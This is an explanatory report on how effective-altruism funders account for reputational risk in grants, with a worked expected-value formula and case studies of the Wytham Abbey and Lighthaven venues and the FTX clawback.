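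Manifund leaves more funding decisions to individuals. Its regrantors choose their own projects, and anyone can browse its public listings and donate. By December 2024 it was listing Lightcone's appeal for LessWrong and Lighthaven, along with a campaign to warn millions of people that AI could soon cause human extinction. Projects that a large donor has dropped therefore have another way to raise money, but a careless regrantor can cause problems for everyone else on the site.

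| Funder | How reputation affects its grants | Whose account this is |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | The donors rule out whole areas, and since October 2025 have considered some of them case by case | Moskovitz and Berger |
| Coefficient Giving | Staff judge each grant and set a higher bar for those that take up Good Ventures' attention | Berger |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | A written limit on countries, and a ban on advocating violence | The fund for the first, Habryka for the second |
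| Longview | Advisers favour grants that look credible and are easy to explain | Habryka |
| Manifund | Regrantors and donors mostly judge for themselves | Manifund |

Moskovitz, Berger and Habryka argued about these costs at length without quantifying them, so an applicant can't tell how much good a project must do to outweigh a given embarrassment. Before applying, applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund or the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, can at least ask whether the funder has a written rule about reputation, whether one person can veto a grant that the staff support, and whether the funder will tell applicants if reputation was the reason for a refusal.

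### Too much weight, or too little

A funder is probably giving reputation too much weight if its staff turn down a proposal before anyone has estimated what it would achieve, because then nobody knows what the funder gives up by being cautious. Another sign is that staff say only "this might look bad" and can't say who would react badly or what those people would do. A colleague could check a more specific worry, such as that the university hosting another grantee would end its contract, by phoning the university.

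Funders can also track what happens to refused projects that find money elsewhere. If these projects run for several years without embarrassing anyone, the funder's staff may be too nervous about reputation. Staff may also be too nervous if applicants spend more of their first meeting on appearances than on the work, or if staff accept a proposal they had refused when someone less controversial submits it with the same plan and budget.

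There are also signs that a funder gives reputation too little weight. The donor keeps finding out about grantees' activities from newspapers or social media, as Moskovitz did. Grant files describe each project's benefits but never mention other groups that would suffer if it went wrong. Staff treat a question about appearances as a lack of courage. Grants go out faster than anyone can check where the money goes. One participant in the 2024 discussion thought that funding in the FTX era had gone to things that looked bad and were bad, and that this had hurt other funders' reputations.

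A funder can defer to others for too long and then cut too broadly. Moskovitz said he had deferred to others "for a really long time, until it became too much". The cuts that followed were broad and surprised some grantees. If a donor tells staff about small discomforts as they arise, staff can adjust individual grants while there is still time.

Funders can keep a list of the grants they refused mainly because of reputation, noting who they thought would react and how. After two years they can compare it with the grants that did cause trouble. If most of the trouble came from projects nobody had worried about, the staff are worrying about the wrong things, and more of the same caution won't help. If the refused projects went ahead elsewhere and caused no trouble, the funder may be too cautious. But two years without trouble are weak evidence about a disaster that staff expected once in fifty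 years.

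## Putting a number on reputational risk in a grant estimate

A funder can try to account for reputational risk by adding two terms to an ordinary grant estimate, one for the harm a project may suffer from other people's scandals and one for the harm its own scandals may do to others. The result will be rough, but calculating it shows which guess the decision depends on.

### The formula

An estimate that ignores reputation compares a project's benefit (B) with its cost (C), and the project clears the funding bar if B is larger. A convenient unit for both is the good that a dollar does at the bar. Coefficient Giving, for example, wants each dollar to help people at least 2,000 times as much as giving that dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In this unit, a $2 million grant costs $2 million, because the funder could have done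 that much good elsewhere. A benefit of $3 million means the project does as much good as $3 million spent at the bar.

Scandals that start elsewhere reduce a project's benefit, B. If q is the chance of such a scandal and h is the share of the project's output it would destroy, the project's expected benefit is B(1 − qh). The expected loss, Bqh, is its exposure received.

Exposure imposed needs a separate term. If p is the chance that the project causes a scandal and L is the resulting loss to others, the expected loss is pL. Small and large scandals differ in both respects, so the funder works out pL for each kind and adds the results, which is what the symbol Σ means:

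Net value = B(1 − qh) − C − Σ pL

The loss to others has four parts:

L = yearly value of the field × share exposed × fraction lost × years

The share exposed is the part of the field's work that outsiders would associate with the culprit. The fraction lost is how much of that work's value disappears. Multiplying by years treats the loss as constant until it suddenly ends, but the same calculation can represent a gradual recovery. A loss that starts at 20% and shrinks steadily to zero over six years equals a constant 20% loss over three years.

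### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A fellowship for new AI safety researchers would cost $2 million and produce $3 million in benefits, so its net value before any allowance for reputation is $1 million. A 10% chance of an outside scandal that would destroy 20% of the fellowship's output reduces the expected benefit by 2%, or $60,000.

The fellowship might also cause a scandal itself. An ordinary scandal, such as misconduct by a director, might put off partners of similar programmes for a couple of years, while a severe one, such as fraud, might make universities and governments wary of the whole field.

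| | Ordinary scandal | Severe scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance (p) | 2% | 0.2% |
| Yearly value of the field | $200 million | $200 million |
| Share exposed | 25% | 100% |
| Fraction lost | 5% | 20% |
| Years | 2 | 3 |
| Loss to others (L) | $5 million | $120 million |
| Expected cost (pL) | $0.1 million | $0.24 million |

In millions of dollars, the net value is 3 × 0.98 − 2 − 0.1 − 0.24 = 0.6. Reputational risk removes 40% of the project's surplus, but the project is still worth funding.

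The funder can now work out how likely a severe scandal would have to be to change the decision. Without the severe case, the net value is $0.84 million. Dividing this by the $120 million loss gives a break-even probability of 0.7%, or about one in 143. This is often more useful than the net value because colleagues can debate whether the real chance is higher or lower. If they disagree about whether it is 0.1% or 0.3%, they would still fund the fellowship, since both are below 0.7%.

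### Why the rare case dominates

The severe scandal is a tenth as likely as the ordinary one but does 24 times as much damage, so it accounts for $0.24 million of the $0.4 million deducted from the estimate for reputational harm. A rare scandal has a higher expected cost than a common one whenever the damage rises by a larger factor than the probability falls. If a severe scandal cost others only $40 million, its expected cost would be $80,000, less than that of the ordinary scandal.

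Experience is a poor guide to such a small probability. The fellowship has about a 98% chance of causing neither kind of scandal, so a funder who ignores the risk will nearly always look right. Even a funder with 300 similar grants and no severe scandal can't rule out a 1% chance per grant, because at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance of such a record. It would take about 430 grants without a severe scandal to provide equally strong evidence against the break-even probability of 0.7%.

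The severe loss also depends heavily on the value of the field, and $200 million now looks low. 80,000 Hours reports that Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. If the field does at least as much good as its money would do at the bar, its value is probably above $1 billion a year. Using $1 billion and changing nothing else raises the expected loss to others from $0.34 million to $1.7 million and lowers the fellowship's net value to minus $0.76 million. The fellowship breaks even when the field is worth about $550 million a year.

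But a larger field is also more varied, and few outsiders would blame a university laboratory for misconduct at a Berkeley nonprofit. So a funder who raises the estimated value of the field should also reconsider what share of it is exposed. If only a fifth of a $1 billion field were exposed to the severe scandal, the scandal's cost would again be $120 million.

### Choosing the inputs

Every input should measure what the grant changes. EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach* advises grantmakers to ask what would happen without the grant. If another donor would pay for the fellowship anyway, the grant adds little benefit and little risk. A small top-up to an existing project also adds little to p, even if the project as a whole is risky.

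Comparison cases give a starting point for the probabilities. One source is the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth. The forum discussion *Rates of criminality amongst Giving Pledge signatories* discusses a count that found 25% of signatories had been accused of financial misconduct and 10% had been "convicted". A lawyer in the comments called the 10% figure false because it included civil judgments, which require less proof than criminal convictions. Others pointed out that the comparison group, founders backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, was younger and had had less time to get into trouble.

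These are lifetime figures, and a grant lasts only a few years. A commenter showed how to convert them to a yearly risk. If 10% of donors have had a scandal in an average of 20 years since they became rich, the risk is about 0.5% per donor per year. For a project that depends on five such donors for three years, the chance that at least one causes a scandal is about 7%, close to the 10% in the worked example. The commenter suspected that the rate for EA's largest donors was much higher, since two of them had felony convictions within a few years of becoming very wealthy, but two cases are too few to establish a rate. Another commenter thought it mattered more how closely the public connects a donor with the cause. Few people judge American universities by any one donor, whereas Bankman-Fried was among the best-known people in EA.

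A funder can break the probability of a project's own scandals into steps, as Coefficient Giving does for benefits. In its example of a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint, staff estimate the chances that official bodies will validate the scanner, that national regulators will use it, and that they will then get lead out of the market. The same method works for harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance of serious misconduct at the fellowship and a 40% chance that it becomes public. Of the public cases, half cause an ordinary scandal for others, one in twenty causes a severe one, and the rest hurt only the fellowship. Multiplying these steps gives the example's 2% chance of an ordinary scandal and 0.2% chance of a severe one. Projects that embarrass others without doing anything wrong need a separate chain, because this one begins with misconduct.

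The size of the loss is harder to estimate. The nearest measured case is the chemical industry, where an average accident lowered the value of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.15%. A share price reflects profits for many years ahead, so if a firm is worth 20 times its yearly profit, a 0.15% fall in its value equals 3% of one year's profit. In the ordinary scandal above, exposed projects lose 5% of their output for two years, or 10% of one year's output, about three times as much. That may be right for charities, whose reputations may be more fragile, but nobody has measured it.

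It helps to use more than one comparison. When GiveWell began checking its disease figures against several sources, it made about $34 million in grants that it otherwise probably wouldn't have made and declined about $14 million that it probably would have made, according to its *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*. Reputational estimates start from much weaker data, so a second source could change them even more.

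A funder should also try a range of values for each input and see how the result changes. The table shows the results of changing one input of the worked example at a time. With the original inputs, the net value is $0.60 million.

| Input | Lower value | Net value | Higher value | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project's benefit | $2.5m | $0.11m | $4m | $1.58m |
| Chance of an outside scandal | 5% | $0.63m | 30% | $0.48m |
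| Chance of an ordinary scandal | 1% | $0.65m | 5% | $0.45m |
| Chance of a severe scandal | 0.05% | $0.78m | 1% | −$0.36m |
| Fraction lost in a severe scandal | 10% | $0.72m | 50% | $0.24m |
| Yearly value of the field | $100m | $0.77m | $1bn | −$0.76m |

The chance of an outside scandal hardly affects the decision here, so staff needn't spend long estimating it. The chance of a severe scandal and the value of the field can each reverse the decision.

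When the range of possible probabilities is wide, the funder should use their average rather than their median. Three equally likely guesses of 0.05%, 0.2% and 1% have a median of 0.2% but an average of 0.42%. Using the average brings the expected cost of the severe scandal to $0.5 million, about twice the earlier figure, and the project's net value to $0.34 million. Uncertainty about a tail risk therefore usually raises its expected cost.

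Forecasters can narrow the range if the question is specific, such as whether, within three years, a national newspaper will report serious misconduct at the project and at least one other AI safety group will lose a grant or partner because of it. "Will this project damage the field?" is too vague to score. Several people should answer separately before they discuss their answers. Most people find it hard to tell 0.2% from 1%, so it may help to ask them how many of 1,000 similar projects would end that way. The funder can later check forecasts of ordinary scandals against events, but there will probably never be enough severe scandals to check forecasts of those.

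### Errors that change the answer

Lost money is easy to count twice. If a donor withdraws $10 million after a scandal and its grantees cancel $10 million of work, the field has lost $10 million, not $20 million. The loss to the world is smaller than that if the donor gives the money to another good cause. A funder also counts the same risk twice if it raises its bar for controversial projects and then subtracts Σ pL.

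The estimate can also leave out the damage a scandal usually does to the project's own work, because L covers only the loss to others. In the example, the combined chance of a scandal is 2.2%, so even if either kind wiped out the whole $3 million benefit, the expected loss would be $66,000. That's small enough to ignore here, but it wouldn't be for a project with a high chance of scandal.

Another mistake is to count harm that has already happened against a new grant. Suppose the fellowship lost two university partners after FTX collapsed. The fellowship's benefit is already lower because it has fewer partners, and refusing the grant won't bring them back. The old scandal matters only if it helps the funder predict future problems, for instance by showing that the same managers are still careless, or if the grant would put the story back in the news.

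Hindsight can also distort the probabilities. After FTX failed, people asked why nobody in EA had investigated whether it was committing fraud. A commenter on *How could we have avoided this* replied that beforehand this was one of many possible failures, and that someone would have had to examine all of them without knowing which would happen. A funder who now checks every cryptocurrency donor but no one else will set p too low for scandals from other sources.

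Projects can also improve other groups' reputations. If the fellowship has a 5% chance of winning over sceptical universities, and that would be worth $5 million to other groups, the estimate should credit it with $0.25 million. This would offset more than half of the deduction for reputational risk. The chemical industry's outreach programme, which probably reduced the spillover from accidents, suggests that such gains are possible. A funder who counts only the bad outcomes will turn down too many projects, especially those that deal with the public.

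Leaving scandals out of a grant estimate amounts to assuming that they have exactly zero chance of harming others, which favours the grant. Sanjay Joshi made a similar point about GiveWell in a critique for the charity analysts SoGive. If there is no good evidence for an extra benefit, such as deworming reducing HIV, it is cautious to assume that the benefit is zero, but assuming that a possible harm is zero favours the charity.

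Treating linked risks as independent can make an estimate too high or too low. An outside scandal may draw reporters to the fellowship and also make the public angrier about anything they find. Suppose a severe scandal at the fellowship has a 0.2% chance of happening in normal times and would cost $120 million, but after an outside scandal the chance rises to 1% and the loss to $240 million. If the chance of an outside scandal is 10%, the average probability is 0.28% and the average loss is $132 million. Multiplying these averages gives an expected cost of $0.37 million, but the correct figure is $0.46 million because the higher probability and the higher loss occur together.

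Links between projects can have the opposite effect. If ten projects share a legal parent, and the main danger to each is a scandal at that parent, adding up ten separate estimates would give a cost of $2.4 million for a single event with an expected cost of $0.24 million. GiveWell has had a comparable problem with benefits. It had not accounted for interactions between programmes, and when it considered the overlap between vitamin A supplements and an antibiotic, it reduced its estimate of the supplements' effectiveness by about 15%.

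The last error is to trust the estimate too much. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (2026), Alex Cohen called the organisation's estimates at the time of a grant "pretty noisy", after a review found one programme twice as cost-effective as expected, and GiveWell has far better data than anyone has on scandals. If the fellowship's benefit were half what the funder expected, its net value would be minus $0.87 million, so an error of that size would matter more than the whole allowance for reputation. A funder should report the result as a range, perhaps from minus $0.4 million to $0.8 million, and shouldn't rank two projects whose estimates differ by $50,000.

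Noise also biases the choice of projects. A funder that picks the projects with the highest estimates will tend to pick ones it has overestimated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. With reputational risk, these will tend to be projects whose chance of scandal it has underestimated. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* recommends sceptical adjustments to the key inputs. The equivalent for scandals is to be suspicious of any probability that is unusually low for that type of project.

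### Whose loss counts

A funder who wants to do the most good should count losses to everyone, but it has an incentive to count only losses to its own grantees. If it did so while supporting a tenth of the exposed work, it would count $34,000 against the fellowship for the risk to others instead of $340,000. A small donor can therefore find a risky project attractive because other funders would bear most of the damage. This gives funders a reason to talk to each other before supporting a project that several of them consider dangerous.

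The opposite problem arises when a funder puts a very high dollar value on avoiding its own embarrassment. As Moskovitz argued, the demands on a funder's attention, the stress and the loss of political influence are real harms. The formula has no separate term for them, so a funder that adds one should state its size. In the example, the project has $0.6 million of net value left and a 2.2% chance of causing a scandal. Refusing it would make sense only if the funder valued avoiding that scandal at more than $27 million, on top of the losses to everyone else. Some donors might accept that figure. Others would probably realise that they had been refusing good projects to avoid a few unpleasant weeks. If a project bothers its donor every month, that burden is almost certain and belongs in C instead.

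The grantee's loss needs no extra term, because B already includes its work. But harm to the victims of the misconduct is separate. If a manager harasses staff, the harm to them counts even if no newspaper reports it and no other project suffers. A funder who considers only reputational risk might conclude that keeping the misconduct secret solves the problem.

The break-even method in the forum post *EAs should probably focus on recruiting the ultra wealthy* is sound, but the result depends on whose losses it includes. The post puts Bankman-Fried's donations at about $190 million. To cancel them out, his scandal would have to deter 38,000 people from giving $5,000 each, which sounds implausibly high. This calculation leaves out the customers he defrauded, as well as the recruits and partners who stayed away. It also assumes that the scandal deterred only small donors. Losing one donor who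 would have given $19 million a year for ten years would have the same effect as losing all 38,000.

### What grantmakers' models include

No grantmaker seems to have published a model that estimates how much a grantee might harm others' reputations. The closest precedents either quantify other side effects or take reputation into account without quantifying it.

GiveWell has the most detailed public models. Its *Qualitative Assessments of Top Charities* explains that GiveWell leaves a factor out if nobody can estimate it reasonably, or if estimating it would take too long for the difference it would make. Reputational risk could fail either test. But GiveWell also keeps a sheet of adjustments for outcomes that its main models don't cover. A funder could likewise put a rough percentage for reputational risk on a separate sheet, which would keep it visible without lending false precision to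 the main estimate.

Rethink Grants, an experiment by Rethink Priorities and the nonprofit Rethink Charity in evaluating proposals, came closer to the formula. For each indirect harm, the team multiplied scores for the number of individuals affected, the size of the effect and the probability, then added up the results. It applied this method to a $100,000 proposal to recruit volunteers who would encourage colleagues to donate to effective charities. The harms it scored included the possibility that people who escaped poverty would eat more factory-farmed meat, but none was a scandal.

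The proposal received 30 points for indirect harms and 30 for indirect benefits, but the team left both out of its cost-effectiveness model because it couldn't quantify them meaningfully. Because points can't be converted into dollars, they don't show whether a harm outweighs a grant's main benefit. Elsewhere in the assessment, a founder's bad reputation in the relevant community could count against funding because it would hold the project back. This criterion covers harm to the project itself but not to related projects.

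Funders of AI safety rely less on models. 80,000 Hours reports that they mostly use rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. Rough calculations help with narrower questions, such as how many people will attend a conference. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an applicant whose last project fell apart because they screamed at their staff, but who has since had anger management training. It asks whether a grantmaker should still apply "a risk penalty", but doesn't suggest how large it should be. A grantmaker who thought the applicant's history doubled the chance of an ordinary scandal, from 2% to 4%, would use the formula to deduct another $0.1 million.

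*Our grantmaking process* describes how the ARM Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from AI, scores applications. One person investigates an application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other fund managers may add their own scores. The fund approves a grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. It also tries to screen out grants that are too likely to cause serious harm. It worries mainly about work that speeds up AI progress and work that makes dangerous AI look safe, but it also avoids people who might commit academic fraud.

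The separate screen is important because an average can hide a warning. If four managers give an application 4 points and a fifth gives it −2, the average is 2.8, which might be enough for approval. The fifth manager may be too nervous, or may be the only one who has heard about a complaint.

### Number, veto, surcharge or written judgement

The simplest alternative to a number is a veto. The funder refuses any project with a certain feature, such as a director who has committed fraud, however much good the project might do. A veto is quick and hard to manipulate. With a number, someone who wants a grant approved can lower the estimated chance of a severe scandal from 0.8% to 0.6%, which is enough to reverse the decision in the example, and nobody can prove them wrong. But a veto gives up a lot of value when the project is very good. If the fellowship's benefit were $30 million, it would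 be worth funding even with a 5% chance of a severe scandal, because its net value would still be about $21 million. Vetoes therefore suit a short list of acts that the funder would refuse to support whatever the benefit.

A surcharge requires more benefit from every project in a class. In the example, reputational risk costs $0.4 million on a $2 million grant, so a funder might require 20% more benefit from all fellowships. This treats similar applicants alike and saves time, but a percentage is the wrong form. The surcharge on a $20 million grant would be ten times the fellowship's, and on a $100,000 grant a twentieth of it, although the risk depends more on who runs a project than on its budget. Manifund had only two full-time staff when its hire of Caroline Ellison caused trouble for other groups. A fixed charge per project would often be more accurate, with a lower charge for small additions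 to existing work.

A written judgement can include details that don't fit into a number. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019) gives a checklist for Open Philanthropy that includes reservations and predictions alongside cost-effectiveness. For reputational risk, the grantmaker might write that a particular university is likely to leave a joint programme if the applicant's founder joins it, and that a different founder would solve the problem. That is more useful to a colleague than "0.2%". But written judgements can also be vague, and "some reputational concern" can mean a cost of $10,000 to one reader and $10 million to another.

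Time also limits the choice. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* says that most grantmakers don't spend long on any one grant, and shouldn't. Coefficient Giving may skip a full cost-effectiveness analysis for grants that are very small or hard to model. For these grants, two written sentences on who might react badly and what they would do are probably enough. A break-even calculation is worth the effort when the grant is large, when staff disagree about it, or when someone wants to refuse an otherwise excellent project. The grantmaker can then write down why the true probability is probably above or below the break-even figure, so that others can check the judgement.

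Funders rarely have to choose only between approving and rejecting a grant, so they can also use the estimate to decide whether to pay for safeguards. In the example, halving the chance of a severe scandal from 0.2% to 0.1% is worth $120,000. If an independent complaints service and a yearly audit would achieve that for $50,000, the funder should add the money to the grant.

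## Two community venues: Wytham Abbey and Lighthaven

An event venue gives a funder more figures to assess than most community projects do, because a building has a purchase price, a resale price and a list of bookings. Wytham Abbey, near Oxford, and Lighthaven, in Berkeley, California, are about the same size and cost similar amounts. Both became known as EA venues and attracted hostile coverage. Effective Ventures closed the abbey after two years and sold it at a heavy loss, while Lightcone Infrastructure has kept Lighthaven open.

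### Why a charity bought a manor house

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a trustee of Effective Ventures, developed the idea. As a doctoral student he had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a German mathematics centre that handles all the arrangements so that visitors can concentrate on ideas. He wanted something similar for people who study what matters most in the world. He estimated that owning a house would cost between moderately less and slightly more than renting venues for events that would have happened anyway. His main argument was that having a house always available would lead to valuable workshops that nobody would otherwise hold.

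He visited three country houses with at least 20 bedrooms within about 50 minutes of Oxford. Wytham Abbey cost about £14.9 million. The other two cost about £6 million and £9 million, but they needed building work that would have added millions of pounds and probably years, and each had only one large room, with space for 40 people at most. Wytham Abbey's floor area is 27,292 square feet, according to PrimeLocation's *Detached house for sale in Wytham, Oxford, Oxfordshire OX2*, so its price was about £546 ($730) a square foot. One academic who defended the purchase noted that new university buildings in the United States typically cost about $800 a square foot.

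Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £17,324,697 to buy, renovate and run the abbey, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation*. Cotton-Barratt and his wife also paid a small part of the cost. Claire Zabel, who investigated the grant, later explained that in late 2021 her team had more money than good projects and was experimenting with approving ready-to-go requests by default. In a survey of about 200 people involved or interested in the field, many had said that in-person events strongly influenced them.

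Zabel's team estimated the net cost in the low millions, because Effective Ventures could resell the house. Open Philanthropy attached the condition that if the venue turned out to be less cost-effective than the alternatives, the proceeds of a sale would pay for Effective Ventures' ongoing operations.

Zabel was also on the board of Effective Ventures, so she had a role on both sides of the grant. One commenter with long experience of charity fundraising was astounded that nobody else at Open Philanthropy had assessed the grant. Another considered the conflict mild, because Zabel had joined the board partly as the funder's representative and gained nothing personally. Even if the conflict was mild, an assessor who wasn't on the board might have asked harder questions about the building.

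### How the house became a "castle"

Few people noticed when *The New Yorker* mentioned Wytham Abbey as a "palatial estate" in August 2022. In early December, less than a month after FTX filed for bankruptcy, the critic Émile Torres tweeted about it, and an angry discussion began on the Effective Altruism Forum. The house has battlements and dates from about 1500, and people soon called it a castle.

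FTX had not paid for the house, but people continued to associate the two. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (February 2026) still linked the owner to crypto in its headline, although the article itself said that the abbey's funding was "non-crypto". Many people also blamed CEA, because its parent charity, Effective Ventures, still shared its name when it bought the house. The staff who ran CEA's conferences and forum had not made the decision to buy it.

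Some defenders treated the problem as "optics", meaning that the public would misunderstand a sensible investment. A commenter replied that the public's suspicion was reasonable, because people who control a lot of money may get carried away and find excuses for luxuries. The commenter added that Cotton-Barratt's explanation contained so few figures that he could have written much the same about a house costing £1.5 million or £150 million. Publishing the estimates would have helped answer this criticism, though the building, with its battlements, would still have looked extravagant.

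A researcher who had held a retreat at the abbey said that groups that rent venues attract almost no criticism, even when they pay more per person than the abbey cost. If so, the critics were responding more to the building's appearance than to its price, and a funder trying to avoid such criticism could end up paying more for a less conspicuous venue.

Two people at Open Philanthropy later admitted that they had focused on the purchase's risk to their own organisation's reputation and neglected the risk to others. Zabel said her team had given too little thought to how it would reflect on everyone else. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive, had not objected because he saw no major risk to Open Philanthropy.

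### What the sale lost

Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) states that the charity put Wytham Abbey on the market in summer 2024 at the price it had paid. The asking price fell from £15 million to £12 million in April 2025 and to £5.95 million that August, according to Discount Property's *Wytham, Oxford, Oxfordshire, OX2 27 bed detached house for sale*.

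Sources disagree about the price and date of Wytham Abbey's sale. The best evidence is the accounts of the seller, Effective Ventures, which record a sale for £6 million in November 2025. Effective Ventures announced on 11 November that the sale was complete. Civil Society gives the price as £5.95 million, which was the last asking price. Some forum users thought the sale took place in February 2026, but that was when the news report appeared.

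The capital loss was therefore about £8.9 million, or 60% of the purchase price. The accounts record a smaller loss of £8,593,798 because they start from a book value already reduced by depreciation.

The house cost money in other ways too. One commenter estimated that £15 million of Oxfordshire property could earn at least £600,000 a year in rent, or about £2.2 million over the three years and seven months that Effective Ventures owned the abbey. The charity also spent £964,251 from the abbey's restricted fund in the year to June 2024, when the venue was open for ten months. The following year, it transferred about £280,000 from its central funds to cover the abbey's running costs, although the venue no longer held events.

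Forgone rent and running costs came to about £1.56 million a year. If renting a comparable venue with meals and staff cost £40,000 for a four-day retreat (an invented figure), the abbey would have needed to host about 39 retreats a year to match the cost of renting. One critic found only eleven workshops listed on its website, which may not have been a full record. The abbey did not have planning permission for use as a conference centre until July 2023, 15 months after the purchase. With fewer than 39 retreats a year, the extra cost would have been justified only by events that would not have happened elsewhere or that went better at the abbey.

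Zabel's low-millions estimate probably understated a weakness in the resale plan. Effective Ventures was most likely to sell if donors ran short of money, and it would then have little freedom to wait for a good price. Few people want a listed house with 27 bedrooms, so even a slightly rushed sale can be expensive. FTX's collapse caused such a shortage seven months after the purchase. A funder can allow for this by estimating the resale price in a bad year instead of an average one.

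### The dispute over why Effective Ventures sold it

Max Daniel, who evaluated the abbey for Open Philanthropy, said that cost-effectiveness was the main reason for his recommendation to sell. He counted three benefits:

- savings on events that would have happened anyway
- events that would not have happened without the abbey
- better conversations than people would have had in another venue

Wytham Abbey's running costs clearly exceeded what Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for its benefits, even without counting the cost of the capital tied up in the house. The abbey would have comfortably met the lower funding bar used before November 2022.

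Daniel then asked whether the abbey might do better in future, which was a closer call. Publicity mattered because some organisations might not book a venue they were embarrassed to be seen at, though some of them were more worried about EA in general. He ranked publicity among his ten most important considerations, but below the abbey's record, its limited number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and his assumptions about which events were valuable. He separately analysed whether Effective Ventures should keep the house with someone else's money, and concluded that it should sell.

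Oliver Habryka had given a different account before Daniel commented. Based on conversations with people close to the decision, he thought it very likely that Effective Ventures was selling to manage its publicity and that nobody had seriously worked out whether the sale made economic sense. He said Open Philanthropy staff had told him that they now gave much more weight to reputation. He also predicted that the house would either stand empty for years or sell at a huge loss, and it did sell at a huge loss after standing empty for about 18 months.

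Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's bar had risen after FTX collapsed and that the Wytham Abbey grant would no longer have cleared it. He regretted failing to foresee that the "castle" would become a symbol of hypocrisy and harm "many people and organizations who had nothing to do with the decision". He didn't regret that the grant fell below the new bar, because he thought a funder whose grants all still look good after its expected funds halve has been spending too cautiously. He also warned that fear for their reputations can paralyse organisations. He still wanted to make large bets that might fail embarrassingly, but with a higher bar for anything that could look extravagant and damage other groups' reputations.

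These accounts conflict on whether anyone did a serious cost analysis. Daniel did one, and his description is too detailed to dismiss as an excuse. Cotton-Barratt, who would probably have kept the abbey, also understood that the decision was based on a proper analysis. He admitted that he had underestimated staffing and maintenance costs, and that the abbey had hosted somewhat fewer excellent events than he had hoped.

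Habryka and Daniel disagree less about whether publicity could have outweighed a favourable analysis. Habryka doubted that a good result would have saved the abbey. Daniel said that if the figures had looked better, he would have studied the wider publicity problem more closely and probably found it "a moderately strong reason" against more funding. He also expected Open Philanthropy's leaders, or possibly its main donors, to examine a positive recommendation unusually closely, which probably affected how hard he looked for ways to rescue the project.

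So the abbey failed on cost, but it might have needed to do better than an ordinary project to survive. FTX's collapse led to both problems by raising the bar for funding and making the public readier to believe the worst about a charity with a manor house, much as the Bhopal disaster had made investors warier of chemical firms.

Habryka later narrowed his complaint to the decision to close the abbey while it was for sale. Keeping it open for those 18 months would have cost about £1 million more than leaving it empty, based on the charity's spending in the two years. Daniel's analysis suggests the extra events would not have been worth that much.

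It is also unclear how much money Effective Ventures lost by selling quickly. It attributed the loss to the market for country estates, and said it had followed advice from property experts and didn't want to speculate on future prices. Waiting would have cost about £520,000 a year (£280,000 in running costs plus a forgone 4% return on £6 million). After two more years, the house would have had to sell for about £7 million to make up for the delay. If it was worth only £6 million by 2025, the loss had already happened before the sale.

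### An inn in Berkeley

Lighthaven used to be the Rose Garden Inn. Lightcone completed the purchase on about 4 November 2022, a week before FTX went bankrupt. Slimrock Investments, a company linked to Jaan Tallinn, lent Lightcone $20 million to buy and renovate the property. The loan works like a mortgage, so the lender can take the campus if Lightcone stops paying. About $3 million more came largely from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy thus helped pay for both venues.

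In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone describes the result as a campus of about 30,000 square feet for conferences, visiting researchers and programmes meant to improve humanity's future. It also hires the space out, so it has some income that doesn't depend on donors. Habryka's early estimate was that bookings had not covered the running costs and that Lighthaven had lost about $1.5 million. But it replaced a shared office that would have cost about $2 million over the same period. Including the $3 million that the loan had not covered, he put the net cost at about $2.5 million.

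That figure depends on the building being worth as much as the $20 million loan. Habryka admitted that the property was very hard to value, and no sale has tested his estimate. If Lighthaven lost 60% of that value, as the abbey did, it would fetch $8 million and leave $12 million of the loan uncovered. Lightcone, or Tallinn's company as the lender, would bear that loss.

### FTX's claim on Lightcone

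FTX's bankruptcy estate sued for about $5 million that FTX had paid in 2022. Habryka broke down the amount in the comments on a forum post by Austin. About $4 million was grants, nearly all of which Lightcone had spent by the time FTX collapsed, mostly on its offices, LessWrong and a related forum for AI alignment research. The other $1 million was a deposit that FTX had put up for the purchase of the inn. Habryka said that Lightcone had never owned this money and that the company that handled the sale still held it. The deposit had been due back the week FTX failed, when nobody was left at FTX to collect it.

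Lightcone offered the estate roughly $700,000 to $900,000, a large share of its assets and cash. The estate refused without a counter-offer. A commenter questioned whether the offer was fair to FTX's victims, since it came to less than a quarter of the grants. Habryka responded to criticism that Lightcone should have returned the money by noting that it had none left. Lightcone was in debt until about the third quarter of 2023, and Open Philanthropy had declined his request for money to repay FTX's creditors.

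Habryka also admitted that he had left some of the estate's messages unanswered in 2023 because every lawyer he interviewed told him to wait. He later thought this advice was probably a mistake. It may have been legally sound, but it let the estate tell a court that Lightcone had ignored its messages, which did not help Lightcone's reputation.

The two sides eventually settled, and Tallinn helped Lightcone pay. The clawback therefore used up donations that could have supported new work. The claim also affected the Center for Applied Rationality, the Berkeley nonprofit that Anna Salamon co-founded, because Lightcone was legally one of its projects. Habryka said the estate addressed everything to the center without distinguishing it from the projects it housed.

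### The Guardian and the Manifest conference

Manifold and Manifund held Manifest, a festival about prediction markets (where people bet on future events), at Lighthaven in June 2024. The Guardian then published an article that linked FTX's money to the venue and reported that the festival's speakers included people who had promoted eugenics or racist ideas about intelligence. Most of Bankman-Fried's money had been spent on offices and websites before the festival, but readers could easily conclude that it had paid for the speakers' platform.

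Members of the community disagreed about whether the speakers should have been invited. Critics said that inviting them made other people unwelcome and damaged everyone associated with the venue. Defenders said that a festival about forecasting should tolerate controversial guests, and that listening to someone is not the same as agreeing with them. The critics' point about attendance matters to a funder even without press coverage, because a venue becomes less useful for its main purpose if a few invitations deter many capable people from coming.

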